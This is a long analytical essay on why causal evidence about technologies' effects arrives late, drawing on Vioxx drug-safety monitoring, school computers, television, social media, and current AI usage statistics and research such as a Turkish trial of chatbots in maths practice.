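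Companies test a medicine's claimed benefits in randomised trials before approval, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. The evidence lag for those benefits is therefore zero or negative. These trials are much worse at finding harm, because they are usually short and small.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known example. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official who testified at the same hearing as Graham, said that about 5,000 patients took it before approval. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) points out that the trials lasted three to six months and involved people at low risk of heart disease. Suppose that all 5,000 had taken Vioxx for three months while 5,000 others took a dummy pill, and that Vioxx raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events from 0.78 to 1.50 per 100 patients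 a year, as a later trial found. The Vioxx group would have had about 19 events and the other group about 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on incident reports, notices that a product was involved in a particular harm or near miss. Doctors and patients send them voluntarily, and companies must pass on serious, unexpected cases within 15 days. An FDA presentation gives a total of about 24 million reports since 1969. In March 2026 the agency moved the reports to a new database, which also replaced its separate system for vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

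Nobody can read millions of reports looking for patterns, so regulators screen them statistically. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis developed using British reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). It divides the share of a drug's reports that concern one condition by the same share for all other drugs. If 30 of 1,000 reports on a new drug concern heart attacks, and 500 of 50,000 reports on all other drugs do, the shares are 3% and 1%, and the ratio is 3.

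(30 / 1,000) / (500 / 50,000) = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which is higher when a gap is harder to explain by chance, was at least 4. In this example chi-squared is about 38, so the result easily qualifies.

The ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk of a heart attack. To calculate the risk, the regulator would need to know how many people took the drug and how many of them had heart attacks. The 30 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. They could also cover nearly all of the users' heart attacks or only a tiny fraction. Doctors leave more than 90% of serious drug reactions unreported, according to an estimate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh,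 Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

The ratio can also change when the number of heart attacks doesn't. If users send in another 2,000 reports about upset stomachs, the share of reports that mention heart attacks falls to 30 in 3,000, the ratio drops to 1, and the signal disappears. News coverage can raise the ratio by prompting people to report heart attacks they had years ago. The FDA also notes that some reports are duplicates and that a report doesn't have to prove the drug was the cause.

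A signal is a reason to investigate. When Evans and colleagues applied the method to 15 new drugs, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions already known to doctors, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed a closer look. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to screen its reports regularly and publish possible signals. The FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* warns that a drug on the list does not necessarily have the listed risk.

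### Follow-up studies and linked records

Someone has to run a study to find out whether a signal is real. The 2007 law allows the FDA to order a company to run one after approval and to change a drug's label when new risks emerge. Before then, the agency had to negotiate the wording of labels, and it took more than a year to get heart risk information added to the Vioxx label, as Kweder says in The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*.

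The same law required the FDA to build a system for searching health records, so that it would not have to wait for reports. The agency launched the project, called Sentinel, in 2008, and it was fully operational by 2016. Sentinel now covers more than 300 million people, according to *Integrating Real-World Evidence in the Regulatory Decision-Making Process*.

Sentinel mainly uses insurance claims. The pharmacy bills the insurer when a patient collects a prescription, and the hospital bills it if she is treated for a heart attack. Insurers put both records into a common format, so researchers can compare heart attack rates among people on one drug and similar people on another. The researchers know how many people are in each group, which they can't learn from incident reports.

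Insurance claims often lack useful information, and seldom show whether a patient smokes. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes work to fill such gaps by linking claims to doctors' records. The system can also be slow. Researchers finished analysing data from five insurers in August 2023 for *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a comparison of blood thinners published in 2026.

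### The trial that first showed the heart risk

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, long before Sentinel existed. Doctors wanted it because it was gentler on the stomach. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so Merck sold a drug that mainly blocked COX-2. Karha and Topol explain that this might endanger the heart because COX-1 also helps blood to clot, while COX-2 produces a substance that restrains clotting. Blocking only COX-2 could therefore tip the balance towards clots.

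Merck ran a large trial, known as VIGOR, to confirm Vioxx's benefit to the stomach. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or to naproxen, an older painkiller (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*). Over a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach problems per 100 patients a year, against 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen.

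The article presented this as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it. VIGOR could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Kweder defends the decision not to include one, since patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have been in pain without treatment and would have left the study.

But the size of the gap made Merck's explanation unlikely. The full data, which the FDA published in 2001, showed 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, so naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled the observational studies of naproxen and found that it lowered the risk by about 14%. At that rate, the naproxen group would have had about five heart attacks without the drug, far fewer than the 20 on Vioxx.

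The published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks. They seem to have occurred after the cut-off date for the article's analysis, which may be why they were omitted. But the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, reported in *Expression of Concern* (2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. The editors learned this from a memo that lawyers had obtained by subpoena. The omission made the danger look confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, the article's data showed 9 heart attacks against 4, and the full data showed 12 against 4.

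### Four years of argument

In April 2002 the FDA added the VIGOR findings to the label and advised against long-term use of the high dose. The new label also included data from a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease that had shown no extra heart risk after 14 months. Graham, who worked in the agency's drug safety office, told the Senate that the change made no difference to how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

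Karha and Topol list five studies of health records, whose estimates for various heart problems ranged from no increase in risk to about three times the risk. Graham led the one with the highest estimate, working with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. The study took almost three years. When he was ready to present it in August 2004, he says, managers threatened to stop him unless he softened his conclusions. Kweder says that colleagues raised questions about the study's design and that Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily.

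Graham blames the FDA's structure. The office that approves a drug also decides what to do if the drug later looks dangerous, so acting means admitting a possible mistake. He also objects that the agency treats a drug as safe until someone shows harm with 95% certainty. That standard helps keep useless drugs off the market, but it makes dangerous ones harder to remove after approval. Lowering it would bring more false alarms, and some patients would lose medicines that help them. Graham's argument is still persuasive for a drug with safer alternatives and millions of users.

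Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx years earlier. By the end of 2000, randomised trials with 20,742 patients had recorded 52 heart attacks, and the pooled risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. The case against Vioxx was somewhat less clear when the comparison groups were separated. A year later, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, the risk on Vioxx was 2.93 times that on naproxen but 1.04 times that on placebo, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 3.12 for the placebo comparison. A regulator could reasonably have doubted that Vioxx was the cause, but the remedy was a trial designed to measure heart risk. Topol's group had been calling for one since 2001, and Merck did not run it.

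### A trial about something else

A study of bowel polyps settled the question of whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck hoped Vioxx might prevent polyps from returning, and because those patients did not need a painkiller, the comparison group could take a placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues) describes the trial, which randomised 2,586 people to Vioxx or placebo for three years. The Vioxx group had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, compared with 26 in the placebo group, and its risk was 1.92 times as high. The trial's safety board stopped it in September 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September.

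Kweder credits the FDA for having required Vioxx trials to monitor heart problems carefully. The requirement deserves some credit, because a polyp study without such monitoring might have missed the drug's effect on the heart. But researchers found the effect when they did only because Merck wanted to sell the drug for another purpose.

Bresalier and colleagues reported that rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk appeared only after 18 months, which would help to excuse the earlier, shorter trials. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron, Sandler and colleagues, 2008), found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the data were consistent with an early increase in risk.

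At the rate seen in the polyp trial, a million people taking Vioxx would have about 7,200 extra events a year. Graham applied the risks from the two trials to estimate 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study implied about 28,000. He thought 30 to 40% of the people affected had probably died. Overall death rates were similar in the two groups in both trials, but the trials were too small to give much information about deaths.

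The evidence lag for Vioxx and heart attacks was one year if counted from 1999 to the publication of VIGOR, a large randomised trial, in 2000. If only a comparison with placebo counts, the lag was six years, because Bresalier and colleagues published theirs in 2005. Either way, almost four years passed between the first strong warning and the drug's withdrawal.

### Whether records would have been faster

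The reporting system gave little warning. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database would have shown, and found that Vioxx crossed the threshold for a heart attack signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards, perhaps because of the publicity and the lawsuits. Doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient with arthritis has a heart attack. The study may somewhat exaggerate the delay, because its listed search terms do not include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack. The FDA was already reviewing reports of heart problems in February 2001, according to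 *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

Health records might have shown the risk much sooner. In European databases covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found 4.5 times the usual rate of heart attacks among Vioxx users by the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a sign of the risk in British records within two years of launch. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier. This method prevents differences between people, such as smoking, from distorting the result. But when sales are rising, it overstates the risk, because patients are more likely to be taking the drug at the later date anyway. The early estimate of relative risk, 3.94, is probably too high for that reason, and the estimate for the full period was 1.83.

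Both teams also knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 2000, a regulator checking whether any new drug caused any disease would have had to distinguish the Vioxx signal from many false alarms. The VIGOR trial would have helped, because its results had already suggested a risk to the heart.

### What makes the measurement possible

Researchers could use data to debate the harm from Vioxx because several conditions held that rarely occur together for other products. Some people now propose a similar monitoring system for AI, and whether it would work depends partly on how many of these conditions hold for AI.

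| Condition | Medicine | School laptop | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined dose | Yes, such as 25 mg a day | Lacking | Lacking |
| Recorded user | Yes, through prescriptions | Yes, where each pupil has a device | Only inside the company |
| Recorded outcome | Yes, for illnesses that lead to hospital | Yes, for test scores | Mostly lacking |
| Legal duty on the maker to test and report | Yes | Lacking | Mostly lacking |
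| Regulator able to withdraw the product | Yes | Lacking | Mostly lacking |

Researchers could compare high doses of Vioxx with low ones because it came in tablets of known strength, whereas what a person does or sees in an hour on a laptop or on Instagram varies.

Prescriptions record who took a drug and when. When people buy painkillers without a prescription, there is no such record, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues list this as a weakness of their study. Schools with a laptop for every pupil can match each device to a name. Social media companies also keep detailed records, but a child who gives a false age appears in them as an adult.

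Hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Annual state tests provide a similar routine record of how students in American schools are doing. But most unhappy teenagers never see a doctor about it, so a change in their mood goes unrecorded unless someone is running a survey.

The legal duty matters because a company has little reason to pay for a study that might damage its product. Merck had to send its data to the FDA, so the three missing heart attacks became public in 2001. Meta had no such duty when it stopped Project Mercury, and no law requires laptop makers to show that their machines improve learning. The European Union's new data-sharing rules impose part of this duty on social media companies.

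The FDA can take a drug off the market, although in this case Merck withdrew the drug itself. No regulator can withdraw school laptops because test scores did not rise, and a district that regrets buying them can only stop buying more. Australia's regulator can fine social media platforms, but it cannot take Instagram off the market on evidence that the app harms children.

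## Why the evidence came late: the cases compared

Vioxx had been on sale for one year when a large trial showed more heart attacks among its users. Most American homes had had televisions for over half a century before anyone published a comparably strong study of television's effect on children's test scores. The table lists these cases with the others, with every lag calculated by the same rule.

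| Case and outcome | Wide use | First large causal study | Lag in years | Who paid for the data | Who held the data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, claimed benefit | Year of sale | Before sale | Zero or less | The maker | The maker and the regulator | Yes |
| Vioxx, heart attacks | 1999 | 2000 | 1 | Merck | Merck, then the FDA | Randomised comparison group |
| Laptops in rural Peru, test scores | 2009 | 2012 | 3 | Peru's government and a development bank | Education ministry and researchers | Yes, from national exams |
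| Facebook at American colleges, mental health | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | College health association | The association, which removed colleges' names | Yes, by luck |
| Social media, under-18s, mental health | 2006 | None yet; 2027 at the earliest | About 21 | No large study yet | Mostly the companies | No |
| School computers in the US, test scores | 1983 | 2007 | 24 | Federal government | Researchers | For the software, but not for computers |
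| Television in the US, test scores | 1954 | 2008 | 54 | Federal government, in 1965, for another study | Open to researchers | No, but older pupils stood in for one |
| Australia's under-16 rule, mental health | 2025 | None yet | Under 1 so far | Online safety regulator | The regulator and the platforms | Yes, one survey |

Some of these lags depend heavily on the choice of start and end dates. If wide use of school computers began in 1995, when Glennan and Melmed put the ratio at one computer for every nine pupils, the lag to the 2007 trial was 12 years. But that trial tested software in schools that already had computers. The effect of the computers themselves on American test scores is still unmeasured after 43 years.

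### Who had to pay

A company must pay for trials before it can sell a new medicine. None of the technologies with long lags came with a rule like that, and American officials knew early that they lacked evidence. In 1986 a task force of state governors complained that schools had bought more than a billion dollars' worth of technology in a few years without enough solid evidence about what worked best, according to Education Week's *Recommendations From Governors' Task Forces on Education* (1986). If Congress had ordered its trial that year, and the trial had taken the same five years, districts would have had the results in about 1991.

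Money was available where the buyer had a stake in whether the technology worked. In 1988 Education Week reported that the Defense Department spent $208 million a year developing educational technology for military personnel, almost seven times the technology-research budgets of civilian agencies such as the Education Department. That money paid for building products as well as testing them, so it doesn't prove that the armed forces knew what worked. But the Defense Department employs the people it trains and suffers directly if the training is bad, while a school district bears no direct loss when its pupils learn slightly less. Civilian spending stayed low. *President Calls for Ed Tech Investment in Strategy Update* (THE Journal, 2015) reported the Obama administration's estimate that research and development came to less than 0.2% in education, compared with as much as 20% of revenue in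 other sectors. In 1997, President Clinton's advisers had asked for 0.5% of school spending to go to research.

Lack of money can't explain the longest lag, though. The federal government paid in 1965 for the test scores used in the television study, which came out 43 years later. The college health surveys that revealed Facebook's effect ended in 2008, 14 years before Braghieri and colleagues published their study. In both cases the data already existed, but it was nobody's job to analyze them.

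A duty to measure therefore seems to matter more than a budget. But Merck formally met its duty and still sold Vioxx for about four and a half years after it learned the trial's results, so the rule for medicines sped up the evidence more than the decision. A government can also get a quick answer without a legal duty, as Peru's did by running a lottery.

### Comparison groups that disappeared

Social media is now so common that finding a representative sample of non-users is "essentially impossible", as Bak-Coleman and colleagues put it. This is a real obstacle today, and people often cite it to excuse the delay.

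These technologies reached some people later than others, so comparison groups existed at first. Television reached some American cities years after others, Facebook took two and a half years to open to all colleges, and American schools took most of the 1980s to get their first computers. The comparison groups disappeared before anyone measured them. Losing them made a late study much harder, but it can't explain why nobody did an early one.

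Australia is the exception. Its law covered every child from the first day, so there was no unaffected group to compare against, and a baseline taken beforehand only partly makes up for that.

### Fast products and bad measures

The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), by a consortium of academics that included Orben and Przybylski, describes a research process that may take four years or longer. Winning a grant can take more than a year, and contracts, ethical approval, data collection and publication follow. By comparison, TikTok passed 15 million British users in two years.

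This is a good explanation of why results go stale. For example, the Facebook that Braghieri and colleagues studied had no news feed. But it doesn't account well for the decades that results took to arrive. Americans waited 24 years for evidence on school software, long enough for researchers to run six four-year studies one after another. Television had the longest lag of all, even though a set bought in 1964 did much the same thing as one bought in 1954.

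Bad measures of exposure wasted a lot of effort. The consortium cites one review in which 92% of the estimates linking social media to anxiety and depression in adolescents relied on self-reports, and another in which only five of 235 measures of social media use drew on recorded data. This helps explain why the field is still unsettled despite its size. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "social media" in March 2026, they found more than 1.5 million publications since 2020.

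But the studies of television, college Facebook and Peru's laptops relied on launch dates or a lottery, so they didn't need data on how long people used each technology. Better logs would have improved the surveys, but they wouldn't have brought those studies forward by even a year.

### Slow outcomes with many causes

Depression and reading ability have many causes, which the UK consortium treats as a central difficulty. Heart attacks have many causes too, but with a randomised comparison group, the trial of Vioxx against naproxen still showed a difference in heart attack rates within months.

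Delay is harder to avoid when effects take years to appear. Nobody could measure the effect of preschool television on 17-year-olds until the children turned 17, and the follow-up in Peru requires a ten-year wait. Even with good planning, some delay is unavoidable in any study of growing up.

### Data that companies kept

Companies clearly held back research on social media by keeping their data private. Meta had the results of its Project Mercury pilot years before outsiders learned of them from a court filing in 2025. The UK consortium notes that independent researchers often spend their effort reconstructing evidence that the companies probably already have.

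But the longest lags were for television and school computers, and no company was withholding the answer in either case. Merck's data were also private until it had to give them to the FDA. Secrecy lengthens the wait when the law lets a company keep its results private.

### Ranking the causes

The lack of a duty to measure ranks first among the causes of delay, because no one had that duty in any of the long cases, while someone did for medicines. Private data rank second, but only for social media. The loss of a comparison group ranks below both because it is largely a result of waiting. Slow outcomes account for a few years of delay in most cases and more for childhood television. Bad measures and fast-changing products rank last because they made the evidence confusing or out of date more than they made it late, although the speed of product change will probably matter more for newer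 technologies.

With so few cases this is a judgement, and someone who cares mainly about social media could reasonably put private data first.

### The cycle that Orben and Matias describe

Some of these causes reinforce one another in a cycle, according to the University of Cambridge's account of *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025). Companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists, who lack the money and data. As a result, governments don't get strong causal evidence when they need it, and they struggle to regulate without it. Companies that face little regulation then have even less reason to pay for research.

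Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund much safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, "which they also decline to fund". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes this as an old tactic, in which industries facing regulation keep calling for more evidence long after it was time to act. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products for decades.

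The cycle describes social media well up to about 2024. Meta stopped Mercury, outsiders lost their data access, and Congress passed no general law. Since then, missing evidence seems to have held back regulation less. Australia restricted accounts, Britain plans to, and Meta settled with the American states, all without a large causal study of teenagers. Public anger and lawsuits led to these measures, but only after about twenty years. Regulation has also led to research, since Wellcome is paying for studies of the planned British ban.

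The cycle fits the older cases badly. Government bodies bought the school computers, so they could have demanded evidence as customers, without regulation. When strong evidence arrived in 2007, it changed little. Orben herself had earlier placed some of the blame outside companies. In a 2020 passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she wrote that her field had "little impetus" to examine its own methods or its part in repeated panics. I find that explanation more convincing for television, where researchers left the data alone without any company needing to hide anything.

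### Benefits went unmeasured too

Companies hiding harm doesn't fully explain the missing evidence, because the benefits of their products are poorly documented too. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, twice searched the websites of every state education department for a large study of what the state got for its spending on school technology. It found none, though states did record how many schools had fast internet.

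Software companies would have gained a great deal from solid proof that their products raised test scores. Most had only small studies, probably because school districts bought the software anyway. The lack of better evidence is more easily explained by nobody insisting on it than by companies hiding it.

Missing a benefit can do as much damage as missing a harm. In Peruvian primary schools, the gains from internet access grew over five years, and a government that ended access after one year would have lost most of them. In a study of 1,387 British 10- to 15-year-olds, which the UK consortium cites, those without a computer had worse mental health during the pandemic than those with one. Poorer families are less likely to own computers, so this is only weak evidence that computers helped, but researchers looking mainly for harm would never follow it up.

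### Perhaps the effects are just small

Most of the effects in these cases are not much bigger than 0.05 SD, and an effect of that size is hard to detect however quickly or slowly researchers work. On this reading, the evidence came late because the effects were small, and nobody was negligent.

The small size of these effects does explain why nobody noticed them without a study. Thalidomide caused birth defects so rare and striking that doctors could spot the pattern, whereas a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients, or slightly lower scores across a whole country, look normal.

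But detecting a small effect requires a larger study more than a longer one. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, Dynarski and colleagues would have needed roughly three to seven times as many classes in each grade, in the same school year. A study that size would have been expensive, but not compared with the $3 billion that American schools spent on technology in 1994. The 2020 trials of leaving Facebook and Instagram detected effects of about 0.05 SD in six weeks because they had more than 30,000 participants. A precise null result would also have been useful, since a district that learns its software adds nothing can buy something else.

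### Perhaps the question was too broad

"The effect of computers" includes the effects of typing lessons, algebra drills and games played secretly in class, and there is no reason to expect these to be the same size. The UK consortium thinks researchers may find stronger effects by studying one part of a system and one experience, such as recommendation algorithms and unwanted sexual content. Montag and Elhai (2026) complain in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress* that researchers can't agree on what "digital well-being" means.

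The surveys of screen time averaged so many activities that they could hardly have settled anything. But the breadth of the questions is a weaker explanation for the delay, because answers to narrow questions were delayed too. Results for individual software products came out in 2009, two years after the average for all of them. Nobody outside Meta could test the effect of hiding like counts, which is a very narrow question.

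Officials also often have to decide broad questions. A minister choosing whether to buy a laptop for every child needs to know the effect of the whole package, distractions included, and the trial in Peru measured that for one type of laptop in one setting. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues rightly note that even a perfect answer about social media's total effect so far wouldn't show which feature to change.

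### Perhaps the evidence came and people ignored it

Whether the evidence came late depends on how strong it has to be. *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958), a large British study of television's effect on the young, came out while many families were still buying their first set. This report doesn't count it as causal evidence because families chose whether to buy a set. Someone willing to act on careful comparisons would say that the evidence on television came almost at once.

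Evidence of harm to individuals can also come long before evidence of average effects. A London coroner concluded that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at the age of 14. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns against confusing harm to individuals with the average effect on all children in its summary of the consortium's work. Medicines regulators act on both kinds of evidence and can end the sale of a drug after a handful of severe reactions, but nothing comparable happens to an app.

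Strong evidence met resistance when it came. THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007) reports that several organisations and individuals in educational technology denounced the 2007 trial as flawed or urged caution about its data. Some of that caution was reasonable, since the trial covered one year and a few products. But buyers who had gone 24 years without asking for a trial were unlikely to stop buying because of one, so I suspect the indifference after 2007 and the delay before it had the same cause.

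The evidence on teenagers and social media is still missing. In 2019, Britain's chief medical officers found too little evidence to establish cause, and the American National Academies reached much the same view in 2024. A 2026 review, *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, reports that weak methods still limit what anyone can claim.

### Cases picked because they were late

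School computers, television and social media are in the table because they are famous for late evidence, so their average lag can't be used to estimate the lag for technology in general. *Television and the Child* shows that some studies are done early. Schramm (1961) gave one reason in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, which is that its British team knew the budget in advance and could plan the whole study before collecting any data, while his own team could not.

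Looking only at late cases would also make any ranking of causes unreliable. If every late case had private data, private data might look decisive even if every case with timely evidence had them too. The table includes Peru, Vioxx and Australia to guard against this, but they are also hand-picked, and Peru is there because somebody measured the effect there.

Lists like this one are also biased in the other direction, because they include only technologies whose effects somebody eventually studied. They leave out radio, whose lag has in a sense never ended.

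A fairer test would list every technology that reached half of homes or schools in, say, the twentieth century before looking up when the evidence came. The historical adoption data behind the UK consortium's chart of how fast technologies spread in Britain could supply the list. Until somebody does this, the table is good evidence that long delays happen and of what they look like, but weak evidence of how common they are.

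### How much of the delay was avoidable

Collingridge's dilemma treats early ignorance about a technology as unavoidable. Some of the delay in these cases was unavoidable, and the cases allow a rough estimate of how much. The estimate below assumes that a school trial takes five years, as Congress's did, and that a social media study takes four, the low end of the UK consortium's range. For television, it assumes that someone could have compared Coleman's scores by 1970.

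| Case | Actual lag | Lag with a prompt study | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| School computers, US | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Facebook at colleges | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Social media, under-18s | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Television, US | 54 | 16 | 38 |

About three-quarters of the waiting was avoidable, in the sense that nothing about the technology or the children required it.

Some rows rely heavily on hindsight. In 2004 Facebook was a student directory, and hardly anyone would have proposed a trial of its effect on depression. For television, few economists used such methods in 1970. School computers are the clearest failure to measure effects early, because their buyers hoped to raise test scores and the tests already existed.

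Much of the delay came from choices made at rollout. If Facebook had picked at random among the colleges it was ready to admit, instead of putting elite universities first, it would have grown just as fast and created a nearly perfect experiment. American schools also got their computers gradually, and a state paying for some of them could have assigned them by lottery, as Peru did.

The cases support Collingridge's worry about entrenchment better than his pessimism about early knowledge. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted people to keep scrutinising technologies after they became entrenched, for as long as debate was possible. Vioxx was easy to withdraw because patients could switch to another painkiller, and Merck withdrew it within weeks of the decisive result. School computers were harder to remove. By 2007 there was one for about every four pupils, and states later moved their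 standardised tests onto them, so a district that decided they weren't worth the money could no longer easily do without them.

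## What is measured about AI in use, and what is not

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and OpenAI announced later that year that its models had more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. On 2 November an OpenAI product manager said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

Most people still do not use AI. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites an estimate of 6.8 billion non-users (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). But some groups adopted AI much earlier than others. Ofcom found that four in five British teenagers were using generative AI in 2023, so for them the lag between adoption and evidence of its effects has lasted about three years.

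Bengio and colleagues call the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research". Researchers know far more about what people ask chatbots to do than about what happens to those people afterwards.

### What the usage data show

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publish regular statistics on what people use their products for. OpenAI explains its method in a guide to the data. Each month it samples 100,000 messages, software strips out personal details, and an AI model sorts each message by topic and by whether it appears to be work-related. No researcher reads the messages. OpenAI adds a small random number to each count so that nobody can tell from the published shares whether a particular message was in the sample.

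Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo, 2026). The largest category is now requests for practical advice, at 28.1%, while coding has shrunk to 4.6%. With a sample of 100,000 messages, the margin of error on a 21% share is about a quarter of a percentage point, too small to explain the fall. But these figures are shares, so the number of writing requests has still grown if people now send over 60% more messages in total than they did in July 2024.

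The coding figure is even harder to interpret because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. Some programmers may have moved to a product outside the sample. OpenAI's guide also limits the sample to accounts with a stated age of at least 18. The statistics therefore cover neither workplaces that buy ChatGPT for their staff nor most schoolchildren, the groups that the arguments about jobs and learning concern.

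The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified what people took away from their conversations. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends, and requests for advice on sleep peaked at around 5 a.m. The 5 a.m. peak is good evidence that people who can't sleep consult Claude, but it doesn't show whether they sleep better afterwards or stay up longer talking to it.

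Anthropic accepts that usage data has limits, and it also surveyed about 9,700 users whose answers it could link to their use. Of the respondents, 86% said AI had made them faster at work and 68% said they learned more with it. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that users' skills could be eroding without their noticing. The respondents were also an unusual group, as 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers.

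Usage data can still help answer questions about effects when combined with other records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) released figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and invited researchers to match them to economic statistics. An economist could check whether employment has fallen most in the kinds of work where use has grown most. This would show only a correlation, but a better one than anyone had for school computers in the 1980s.

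### How a private conversation becomes a statistic

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so companies can't simply hand the conversations to researchers. Anthropic addresses this with a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A researcher writes a set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The system groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The system drops any cluster with too few people or conversations. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts.

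In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups each use the tool on about 250,000 conversations: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have made people more positive, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies.

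The groups could publish unflattering results, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people misuse Claude. Social media companies rarely gave outsiders this much freedom. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, made the final decision on what data to share, and altered or removed clusters that covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Most of the removals concerned ways around Claude's safeguards.

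The tool makes mistakes that are hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations to check. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial, and problems will look far more common than they are. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer. It removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. The outside groups could first test their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people in that collection use chatbots more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data.

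The larger limit is that each study draws a new random sample. This keeps anyone from building up a picture of one person across several studies, which protects privacy but also prevents researchers from following people over time. They can learn how many people talk to Claude about loneliness in May, for example, but not whether those people are lonelier in November.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

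The trial that comes closest to answering parents' questions about AI and homework took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues published it as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand pupils, to three ways of practising maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on teachers' notes about common mistakes. The rest had only their books and notes. Every pupil then sat an exam without AI.

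| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

A school that looked only at the practice sessions would have judged both chatbots successful. Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem either, because those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. This is a good reason to doubt the 68% of Claude users who say they learn more with AI, although adults at work may learn differently from teenagers who want to finish an exercise.

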